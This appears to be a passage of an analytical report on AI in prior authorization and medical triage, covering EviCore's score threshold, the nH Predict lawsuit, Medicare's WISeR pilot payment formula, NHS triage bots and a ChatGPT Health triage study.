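EviCore's algorithm gives each request a score, which former employees described to ProPublica as its chance of approval. The company sends requests that score below a threshold it chooses, which some insiders called "the dial", to its reviewers. The former employees said EviCore can increase refusals by reviewing everything that scores under 95%, or reduce them by setting the threshold below 75%.

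A hypothetical example shows how much the score threshold can affect outcomes. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 500 score 95% or higher, 300 score between 75% and 95% (averaging 85%), and 200 score below 75% (averaging 50%). Suppose also that the scores correctly predict the reviewers' decisions.

| Threshold | Approved at once | Approved after review | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 800 | 100 | 100 |
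| 95% | 500 | 355 | 145 |

Raising the threshold increases refusals by 45%, although no reviewer has become stricter. The 45 additional refusals might all be justified, in which case the lower threshold was allowing unnecessary care. The scores cannot be used to check this, because they predict EviCore's decision, not the patient's need.

A payer interested only in money would set the threshold by price. If a review costs v, the service costs c and the score is p, a review saves (1 − p)c on average, so it pays for itself when

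p < 1 − v/c.

If a review costs $50 and there are no appeals, the threshold is 98.6% for Cupp's $3,500 catheter exam and 84.1% for his $315 stress test. A payer following this rule would review a request for the catheter exam even if the request had a 98% chance of approval.

EviCore's contracts can strengthen this incentive. Some insurers pay it a flat rate. Others use risk contracts, which make EviCore responsible for paying the claims. If EviCore lowers an insurer's $10 million annual MRI bill, it keeps the savings or shares them with the insurer. Former employees also said that when EviCore had not saved enough to justify its contract, it sometimes adjusted the algorithm without telling clients. It could also loosen the threshold when doctors or employers complained about refusals.

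Cigna, replying for EviCore, said that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden". It said that reviewers work separately from the teams that build the algorithms and negotiate contracts, and that EviCore bases its decisions solely on its guidelines, which it interprets the same way for every client. Even if all of this is true, adjusting the algorithm still changes how many requests the reviewers see. The algorithm itself only approves requests, as the company says, but how many it approves is a choice that can affect EviCore's income.

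Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of reviews did not appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by payment tied to cutting claims, because the law requires objective evaluations. In Arkansas, which publishes refusal rates, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. The rate for Medicare Advantage in 2022 was about 7%, but EviCore specializes in expensive procedures, which may be refused more often whoever reviews them.

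### What the refusal figures show

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The three companies cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Axios (2024) reported that the insurer's refusal rate rose each year while it was introducing automated processes. The American Hospital Association (2024), the hospitals' trade body, highlighted the report's finding that all three insurers refused post-acute care far more often than other care between 2019 and 2022.

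The staff concluded that the insurers were deliberately targeting costly stays to increase profits. The documents may well support that, but the doubling does not show what AI contributed. UnitedHealth has given sworn evidence in the Clemens suit that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, which also provide post-acute care. The pandemic disrupted hospital care in 2020, which makes that year a poor baseline.

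An insurer's overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests it receives. KFF reports refusal rates of 12% for nursing stays and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation. At those rates, if an insurer that had received only nursing requests began receiving a quarter of its requests for rehabilitation, its overall refusal rate would rise from 12% to 22.5% without it deciding any case differently. A shift that large in two years is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

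Refusal rates also don't show how many refusals were wrong. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimated this from a review of case files. According to Mondaq, the investigators drew a random sample of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued between June 1 and 7, 2019, and kept 247 prior-authorization cases. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The reviewers judged that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

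The 13% figure is better evidence about wrongful refusal than any count of appeals, because it includes patients who never appealed. According to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022), these refusals occurred because insurers applied criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, demanded unnecessary documents, and made errors in both manual and computerized review. Since the sample mixes human and computer errors, the 13% is not an error rate for AI. UnitedHealthcare did not start using nH Predict until July 1, 2019, about three weeks after the sampled week, so its refusals in the sample cannot reflect that model.

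The inspector general found in 2026 that naviHealth had denied 14% of the nursing-facility requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a statement from the nursing home trade body AHCA/NCAL. This comparison does not isolate the effect of naviHealth's model, nH Predict, because naviHealth may receive different cases, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the model for admission requests in May 2023.

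### The Lokken suit

The case Carol Clemens joined is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose Medicare Advantage benefits UnitedHealth refused because of nH Predict, but the court has not yet certified such a class. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a class action on nearly identical facts (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

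In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Both depend on coverage documents in which UnitedHealthcare told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court will therefore consider who or what made the decisions, not whether patients were entitled to more care, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not establish how many refusals were wrongful.

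UnitedHealth's main defense is that physicians made every refusal. It wanted to settle that question for the named plaintiffs before the court considered anyone else, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the plan. Her March 9 *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its projected savings from buying naviHealth, performance evaluations of the staff who make recommendations about post-acute care, and records from its internal AI review board. These documents could reveal a good deal about how managers used the model's forecasts. But Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for the model's data, rules and source code, so outsiders will still be unable to test how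 accurate the forecasts are.

Elkins later gave the company until April 29 to produce the material, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and required the case to be ready for trial by about December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip, because on September 1 the court postponed the plaintiffs' expert reports by a month and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

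At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent people from suing over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The defense is aimed at the damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid as much had they known about nH Predict.

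The most widely repeated claim from the suit is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* states this on its opening page, but its later paragraphs instead allege, "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of refusals are reversed through internal appeals or before a federal administrative judge. This overturn rate covers only contested refusals, and the allegation doesn't tie those refusals to the model. UnitedHealth Group denies the figure and says it appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

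The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, a number that comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. Even if both numbers are accurate, they barely narrow the possible error rate. Of 10,000 refusals, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. The other 9,980 could all be correct or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

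Better data suggest that far fewer than 90% of refusals in Medicare Advantage as a whole are wrong. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Successful appeals amounted to roughly 10% of all refusals, close to the 13% that the inspector general's experts judged wrongful in 2019. The two figures measure different things in different years, but they show that most refusals can be correct even when most appeals succeed. Neither figure measures nH Predict's error rate. Because the tool forecasts length of stay, measuring its error would require comparing predicted days with the days patients needed, and nobody has published such a comparison for the patients in the suit.

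### Savings and speed

There is strong evidence that prior authorization saves payers money. Brot and colleagues found a net saving of about $86 per person per year in Medicare's drug program. Medicare's spending on repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, a service with a long history of fraud, also fell sharply after it began requiring advance approval for them. Neither result needed AI, so both are evidence for prior authorization itself rather than for the software used to automate it.

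In its marketing, EviCore promises insurers $3 in lower spending for every $1 they pay it. The company's work for Vermont's Medicaid program shows one way such savings can arise. Requests for cardiology scans fell by 38% in a little over a year, and one quarter's requests for radiology scans fell by 16%. An EviCore executive called this a "sentinel effect", in which doctors who know someone is watching make fewer inappropriate requests. Doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company takes too much effort. Both probably happen. Refusal rates don't include requests that doctors never make, so prior authorization can save a lot of money and keep patients from care they need even when the refusal rate is low.

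The clearest benefit of automatic approval for patients is that it removes the wait of several days that a paper request can involve. Aetna told ProPublica that it approves some services in real time and never automates refusals on grounds of medical necessity, so insurers can offer instant approvals without letting software refuse anyone. How many patients benefit depends on the threshold. In the example of 1,000 requests, raising it from 75% to 95% takes instant approval away from 300 people, 255 of whom the reviewers still approve.

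## Medicare's WISeR pilot and its payment contract

Companies like EviCore negotiate their contracts with insurers in private, but Medicare has published how it pays companies for similar work. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Six technology companies, one each in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, use AI to help review 13 services. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion surgery on the neck, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that will not heal.

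The pilot applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly and has rarely required advance approval. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) estimates that about 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services in 2024.

### Two routes to the same company

Prior authorization is optional under the pilot. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first and send in the claim. The regional contractor that processes Medicare claims then holds the claim and passes it to the same company, which asks for the patient's records and decides whether Medicare should pay. By then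 the doctor has done the work and may have bought an expensive implant, so a doctor who skips prior authorization risks losing the whole fee.

The US health department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that its pilots affect only those who volunteer. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO answered that doctors' and hospitals' participation is "largely involuntary", because one of the companies judges their claims whichever route they take. In 2016, GAO had found that fewer than 1% of Medicare claims went through any manual review.

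Doctors cannot appeal a refused request directly. They can resubmit it as often as they like, or treat the patient anyway, wait for Medicare to deny the claim, and appeal the denial.

### The payment formula

CMS pays the companies nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, it calculates a payment in four steps, which amount to

payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q.

B is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit at which a patient received the service. CMS adjusts it to current local prices and leaves out the patient's share of the bill. D is the WISeR discount, the share of the state's 2025 claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. It removes savings that Medicare was already making before the pilot. The 25% is the payment rate, which is the same for every service and state. Q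 is the quality multiplier, which depends on the share of available quality points the company earned that quarter:

| Quality score | Quality multiplier |
|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% |
| 60–84% | 95% |
| Below 60% | 90% |

When a company denies a claim after treatment, CMS uses the same method but replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim.

Suppose the benchmark is $17,200, which KFF reports as the average Medicare payment in 2024 for a visit involving a nerve stimulator, and that the discount is 5%, an invented figure. With the best quality score, one refusal earns the company

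$17,200 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $4,085.

With the worst score, it earns

$17,200 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.90 = $3,676.50.

The lowest possible score therefore costs the company $408.50 per refusal. A company with 1,000 lasting refusals and a top score would earn slightly more if it added 112 refusals, even if its score fell to the bottom tier.

The benchmark counts the full price of the refused service as savings. If the patient has a different procedure instead, Medicare pays for it, but the company's fee stays the same. The company also never pays for a hospital stay that follows a refusal, so it doesn't have the limited financial reason some insurers have to be cautious about refusing care.

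Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. It pays another group of auditors based on the overpayments they recover, but GAO points out that those auditors review only claims that Medicare has already paid. Their mistakes cost doctors money, while a WISeR company's mistake can leave a patient untreated.

In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises to pay companies only if they reduce "wasteful, inappropriate care". It uses refusals that are not overturned as a proxy for this reduction. The payment formula does not account for whether the patient needed the treatment, so the safeguards have to ensure that companies refuse only unnecessary care.

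### What each safeguard rewards

Software alone can approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and the clinicians work for the company that collects the fee. Review makes refusing more expensive than approving, and for an inexpensive service the clinician's time might cost the company more than the refusal would earn. For a nerve stimulator, the cost of review hardly matters. If a review costs $50, the company profits as long as about one review in 80 leads to a lasting refusal.

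Unlimited resubmissions give the companies a better reason to be careful. A company pays for each further review itself, and it loses its fee if it approves a resubmission that arrives within 120 days of the first decision, so it has little to gain from refusing a request that the doctor will soon resubmit with better evidence. But it gains most from refusing requests that doctors then abandon, whether or not the patients needed the treatment. It can also gain from delay, because it keeps its fee if it approves a request resubmitted after the 120 days.

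CMS also pays only once per patient and service, so a company can't collect a new fee each time it refuses the same request. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this encourages an accurate decision at the first review. It does discourage repeated refusals, but a company still earns nothing for a correct approval and the full fee for a wrongful refusal that goes uncontested. The Participant Guide also treats a request made after 120 days as new for payment purposes, so a company could apparently earn a second fee by refusing the same patient again after that.

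If an appeal succeeds, the company loses its fee or must repay it. The formula adds no fine, so the company ends up roughly where an approval would have left it, minus the cost of the reviews. If resubmissions and appeals reversed half of its stimulator refusals, it would still earn about $2,000 per refusal on average. An appeal also requires a denied claim, so someone must first provide the treatment with no assurance that Medicare will pay. If the patient goes without the implant, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps the fee.

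Audits are the only safeguard that can catch a wrongful refusal nobody contests. CMS checks samples of decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and includes the results in the quality score, but a poor score reduces payments by at most 10%. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the pilot, but these stronger penalties may be awkward to impose because each company handles a whole state.

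### Refusals and delays in the first months

Much of what the public knows about the pilot's operation comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of the pilot, sued CMS for its records in March 2026. Cohen (2026) presented about the first 1,000 pages in September in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

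According to the records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. EFF opposes the pilot, but these numbers come from status reports in the government's files. The number of refusals is high for services that reached about 207,500 people a year in all six states, though one patient can account for several requests.

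A count of refusals does not show how many were wrong. Companies can refuse a request because of a technical error in the paperwork, and some doctors will have obtained approval on a second attempt. Some of the refused treatments may have been unnecessary, and CMS hired the companies to find such treatments. Estimating wrongful refusals would take an independent review of case files, like the inspector general's study of Medicare Advantage. CMS's audits could provide something similar if the agency published the results.

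Figures from Texas suggest that many initial refusals are later reversed. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere, the company reviewing requests there, approved 62% at first submission and 84% after physician review, by its own count. The remaining refusals, about 16%, are roughly twice the rate in Medicare Advantage, though that program's rate covers a much wider range of services. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center running the pilot, said the agency expected some difference from Medicare Advantage at the outset. Approval rates may rise as doctors learn which records the companies want.

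The evidence of delay is stronger. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, though a single case is weak evidence of the usual wait. Washington state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that procedures patients used to receive within about two weeks were taking four to eight. At the University of Washington's hospitals, the average response took 15 to 20 days, compared with three days for ordinary requests and one day for urgent ones before the pilot. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for steroid injections in the spine.

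These figures appear in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot. The hospitals also have an interest, since they earn money from the procedures. But they know when they submitted their requests, and waits of two or three weeks are consistent with the delays in CMS's files.

The report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. His doctor recommended a spinal injection in February, and Virtix refused the request on March 4. Edgerly could not drive or leave the house, and cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but his provider would not accept the money while contesting the refusal. Virtix approved the injection on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, and he has since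 been able to walk again. Virtix would earn no fee for this case if the approval came through a resubmission, but Edgerly still spent those weeks in pain.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS kept the start date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Under that plan, it would have earned no fees for refused requests and would have approved any unnecessary care the pilot was meant to stop.

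Ohio doctors nevertheless complained in March that patients were waiting for weeks. One doctor reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that must accompany a claim. If Innovaccer was still approving everything then, the review requirement was harming patients through delays alone. PYMNTS attributes some of the delays in Ohio and Arizona to broken portals and mismatched billing data rather than to the AI.

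CMS noticed many of these failures early. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS asked Virtix about blank letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about its compliance with the pilot's guidance.

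CMS was toughest on Innovaccer, whose online portal was still not working after a one-month extension. On February 20 the agency demanded a corrective action plan and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines. It later ordered Virtix to submit a plan too, because Virtix was answering requests too slowly. The demand to Innovaccer came first, according to records released in October, although Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called the Virtix order the agency's first acknowledgment of failure.

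Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but Hanson notes that they do not show whether any patient lost necessary care.

### The argument about waste

CMS says the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. The companies must apply Medicare's existing rules, and doctors must supply the same evidence as before, only earlier. This avoids one problem with some private insurers, which add their own requirements. CMS has also limited the pilot to nonemergency services with published coverage criteria, and it plans to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always meet those criteria.

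The agency argues that unnecessary procedures harm patients as well as taxpayers. A patient who receives an unneeded nerve stimulator still faces the pain, bleeding and risk of infection of an implant. Before the pilot, Medicare examined so few claims by hand that a dishonest provider had little reason to fear a review.

Skin substitutes are CMS's best example. Medicare spending on them rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF. The number of patients receiving them rose from about 60,900 to 98,000 over that period, but the average payment per visit rose much faster, from $2,300 to $21,200. Federal investigators also found several cases of fraud.

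Higher prices caused most of this increase, and prior authorization cannot lower prices, although it can stop unnecessary treatments. CMS addressed price separately from the pilot. Since January 2026 it has paid a fixed national rate of about $127 per square centimeter for skin substitutes, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024, and it expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90%. Spending on the pilot's other services rose by 6.6% in the five years to 2024, less than the 9.5% increase in Medicare's overall spending on doctors and outpatient care.

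The price cut also reduces what the companies can earn by refusing skin substitutes. If the average visit now costs a tenth of its 2024 price, or about $2,100, a company earns roughly $500 per refusal, assuming the same 5% discount as before. Refusing a nerve stimulator still earns about $4,000, so the contract offers a much smaller reward for stopping skin substitutes, the service that best illustrates the waste.

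Few of the pilot's patients are likely to seek skin substitutes. Nationally, 86% of people who received one of the services in 2024 had treatment for bone, joint or back pain, and 9.3% received skin substitutes. The pilot excludes skin substitutes in states without a local coverage rule for them. According to a background document published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they made up under 1% of requests in Washington state, though that figure comes from supporters of repeal.

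The other services may still involve waste, since steady spending can include many unnecessary injections. But the case for reviewing them depends on how often doctors provide them in violation of Medicare's rules, which can't be inferred from the growth in skin substitute spending.

### Attempts to end the pilot

Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that it should have, because the notice creating the pilot was legally a rule. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and did not change Medicare's coverage requirements. GAO replied that the notice moved decisions from the regional contractors to companies with new technology and a financial stake in reducing payments, which could change the outcome of claims. GAO did not find that the companies were making worse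 decisions, and said the pilot's eventual effects were unclear.

The ruling allowed opponents to seek repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress special procedures for cancelling agency rules. On July 16 the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up the repeal resolution. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines.

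Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would ban federal funding for WISeR and any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that kept the pilot running. The stopgap expires on December 11, so opponents could add a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

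In a June letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot. Without data on how often the companies' refusals were wrong, Congress cannot tell how much of any saving came from stopping waste.

Unless Congress intervenes, the pilot will run through 2031, and CMS may add services, companies and states. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. According to the document, some of these would need faster decisions, but in the pilot's first months several of the companies could not meet a three-day deadline for nonemergency care.

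## Triage bots between patients and clinicians

A triage bot starts earlier than insurers' software, which usually works from a doctor's notes. The patient may know only that something hurts. The bot asks questions, estimates how urgent the problem is and chooses a next step, such as emergency care, an appointment, a visit to a pharmacist or advice on self-care. Some bots book the appointment themselves, while others put the patient in a queue for staff to check.

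Scripted symptom checkers follow a branching list of questions that clinicians wrote. A patient who reports a cough may next see a question about breathlessness, and answering yes leads toward urgent care. Clinicians can inspect every branch, and the same answers always produce the same result. But a script can't handle a symptom the clinicians left out, and patients have to describe their problem using the answers it offers.

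A language model writes each question in response to what the patient has already typed. Google's medical chatbot AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Before giving its assessment, it summarizes what the patient has said so that the patient can correct any errors. Such a system can interpret vague complaints, such as a chest that feels funny on the stairs. But it may respond differently to the same words on different days, and clinicians cannot check its rules in advance as they can with a script.

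Early language models did not clearly improve on scripted symptom checkers. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* counted how often each system rated a case as dangerously less urgent than physicians did, using the cases of 37 emergency department patients. Ada did so in 14% of cases, WebMD in 19%, ChatGPT 4.0 in 22% and ChatGPT 3.5 in 41%. The gap between Ada and ChatGPT 4.0 was only three patients.

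The way a system collects information can also affect patients' experience. Ge and Clarke (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care*, analyzed 287,194 responses to a 2022 survey of patients in England. Some practices used a long form that mixed set questions with free text. At practices where patients used this form heavily, the odds of reporting a good overall experience were about 20% lower than at practices where they used it little. At practices with a short free-text box, heavy use was associated with better experiences. The two groups of practices also organized their work differently, so the length of the form may not be the cause.

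### Who has to use one in England

Patients in England sent 6.5 million online requests to their family doctors' practices in September 2025, up from 4.4 million a year earlier, according to NHS England's *Millions more online consultation submissions by patients to practices in September* (2025). Since October 1, 2025, every practice has had to keep its online system open throughout working hours. Some practices also use "total triage", in which staff or software assess every request before anyone books an appointment. NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, does not require total triage.

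Most online forms go to an inbox, where receptionists or a doctor sort them, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. Rapid Health's Smart Triage instead sorts requests automatically and offers appointments immediately. More than a million patients can use it through the NHS App. It ranks urgency and routes patients using clinician-defined protocols and locally agreed rules, according to Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026).

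My NHS GP, an AI triage tool in the NHS App, asks patients tailored questions, then directs them to a service or passes their answers to clinicians. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that it will reach more than 200,000 patients over the next year and all users of the app by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in other ways, which matters because only 49% of people in a Health Foundation survey were willing to use the tool.

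In principle, anyone in England can contact a GP practice without using online triage. Practices have had to accept telephone calls and walk-in visits since 2004. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* confirms that patients who cannot or do not wish to use digital services must have another route.

These routes do not always work. Healthwatch Birmingham and Solihull's *Your ongoing experiences of digital GP booking systems*, based partly on a 2026 survey of 140 people, found that most could still phone or visit their practice, but staff sent many of them back to the online form. A minority could book only online. One patient quoted in Healthwatch Warwickshire's *GP Online Triage* (2025) was told to use the form and, having only a landline, had to wait beside it for a call back. Re-engage (2026), a charity for older people, found that one in three people aged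 75 and over could see their doctor only by booking digitally. Its survey had 668 respondents, according to Digital Health's *GP online bookings causing isolation for older people, finds study*.

Older and disabled people are overrepresented in these surveys, so the average patient probably has less trouble. In a national survey of more than 650,000 people, 58% found it easy to contact their practice through its website, up from 51% a year earlier, according to Healthwatch's *Our response to GP Patient Survey 2026* (2026). But patients who phone and are sent back to the form effectively have to use online triage. Other callers may not avoid the software either, because practices can also use Smart Triage over the telephone and at the front desk.

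Other patients use the form when they should call or come in, even though their practice may tell people with urgent problems to do so. In the *Survey of GP practices in England* (2025) by the BMA, the doctors' union, 70% of the 1,341 practices surveyed reported medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent problems submitted as routine ones. One patient who had a fever, was breathless and could not get out of bed sent a form at 6:20 p.m., ten minutes before closing, and needed an ambulance to hospital for sepsis. Some patients changed their answers after the software declined an urgent request. The BMA is in dispute with the government over the new rules, and practices with problems may have been more likely to respond, so the 70% figure could be too high.

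Automated triage can greatly benefit both practices and patients. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports an independent evaluation at a practice in New Malden. Waits for bookable appointments fell from 11 days to three, same-day appointments fell by 69%, and the practice delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone. But these figures come from a single practice and don't measure whether the software sent urgent patients to the wrong place. A system that misclassified urgent cases as routine would also reduce same-day appointments.

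The pilot behind My NHS GP reduced the number of patients waiting on the phone by 29% at a Sussex practice, but Pulse notes that NHS England has not said how many patients used the tool or whether the calls became online requests instead. The University of Manchester's *AI triage in general practice* may provide a better test. The study compares how quickly 20 practices with an AI triage feature and 20 without it complete urgent requests.

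### What a stricter threshold saves

A triage bot's sensitivity is the share of urgent cases it sends to a clinician, and its specificity is the share of non-urgent cases it doesn't send. Suppose 10,000 people contact a group of practices, and 200 of them have urgent problems. A bot with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity sends 180 of the urgent patients to a clinician and misses 20. It also sends 1,960 of the 9,800 non-urgent patients, so only about one in 12 of the patients it sends has an urgent problem.

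The practices could raise the threshold, so that the bot requires stronger signs of urgency, or lower it. The table uses invented but plausible figures for both settings.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent cases missed | Non-urgent patients seen | Total appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 10 | 3,920 | 4,110 |
| Middle | 90% | 80% | 20 | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| High | 80% | 90% | 40 | 980 | 1,140 |

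Raising the threshold from low to middle saves 197 appointments for each additional urgent patient missed. Raising it from middle to high saves 1,000 appointments but misses 20 more urgent patients, or one for every 50 appointments saved. The second increase therefore misses about four times as many urgent patients per appointment saved.

Overall accuracy would hide this danger because it rises from 80% at the middle threshold to 90% at the high one, even though the bot misses twice as many urgent patients.

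As with an insurer's gate, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed case might mean a day's delay in treating a painful infection or a death from sepsis, so a single threshold for everything urgent is probably a mistake. Unnecessary appointments can also harm patients, because someone with an early cancer may wait longer if clinicians spend their day on colds.

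In England, practices make much of this choice. NHS England leaves the definition of "urgent" to local clinical judgment. Another product, GP Triage (2026), lets each practice decide whether to add a patient to a duty doctor's list, ask them to call or send them to an outside service when it has no suitable appointments left. Patients with the same symptoms could therefore see a doctor if the practice has appointments left but be sent to a pharmacist if it doesn't.

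A sensible reason to let practices set the triage threshold is that they know how many clinicians they have. But practices benefit from every appointment saved, while patients suffer most of the harm from missed cases. A national body could set a minimum sensitivity for emergencies and let practices adjust the threshold for lesser problems. It would also have to pay for the extra appointments, or overstretched practices would have a strong reason to evade the minimum.

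### Advice a patient cannot ignore

Most experiments on AI triage involve chatbots that people choose to consult. Their results need some adjustment before they apply to a mandatory gatekeeper, because people can ignore optional advice they distrust. Suppose a bot wrongly reassures 20 patients who need urgent care. If the bot is optional and 60% of them believe it, 12 will delay seeking care. If the same bot controls appointments and only one in ten finds a way around it, 18 will be delayed.

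Making a triage bot mandatory also changes who uses it. People who volunteer to use a chatbot tend to be comfortable typing and reading on a screen. Mandatory use adds people who would have avoided the bot, including some whose illness makes it hard for them to explain themselves. Accuracy measured among volunteers may therefore overstate the bot's accuracy once everyone has to use it.

It also matters when a triage bot recommends more care than a patient needs. A person with a sore throat can ignore a chatbot's mistaken advice to see a doctor, but a gatekeeper that makes the same error may book the appointment, leaving one fewer for somebody else.

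### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage advice (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, which produced 960 responses in total. The chatbot had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

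The system under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, mostly by one level, but sent none of them to the emergency department. It did much better on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, missing none in 128 responses.

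Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed ChatGPT Health's response. One scenario involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when the message contained only the symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. In borderline cases, remarks that played down or exaggerated the problem raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all stayed within a range the physicians considered acceptable.

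The 51.6% figure comes from 64 responses to only four case descriptions, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the study, reports that its reviewing physician did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health made 5 errors in 32 responses, or about 16%.

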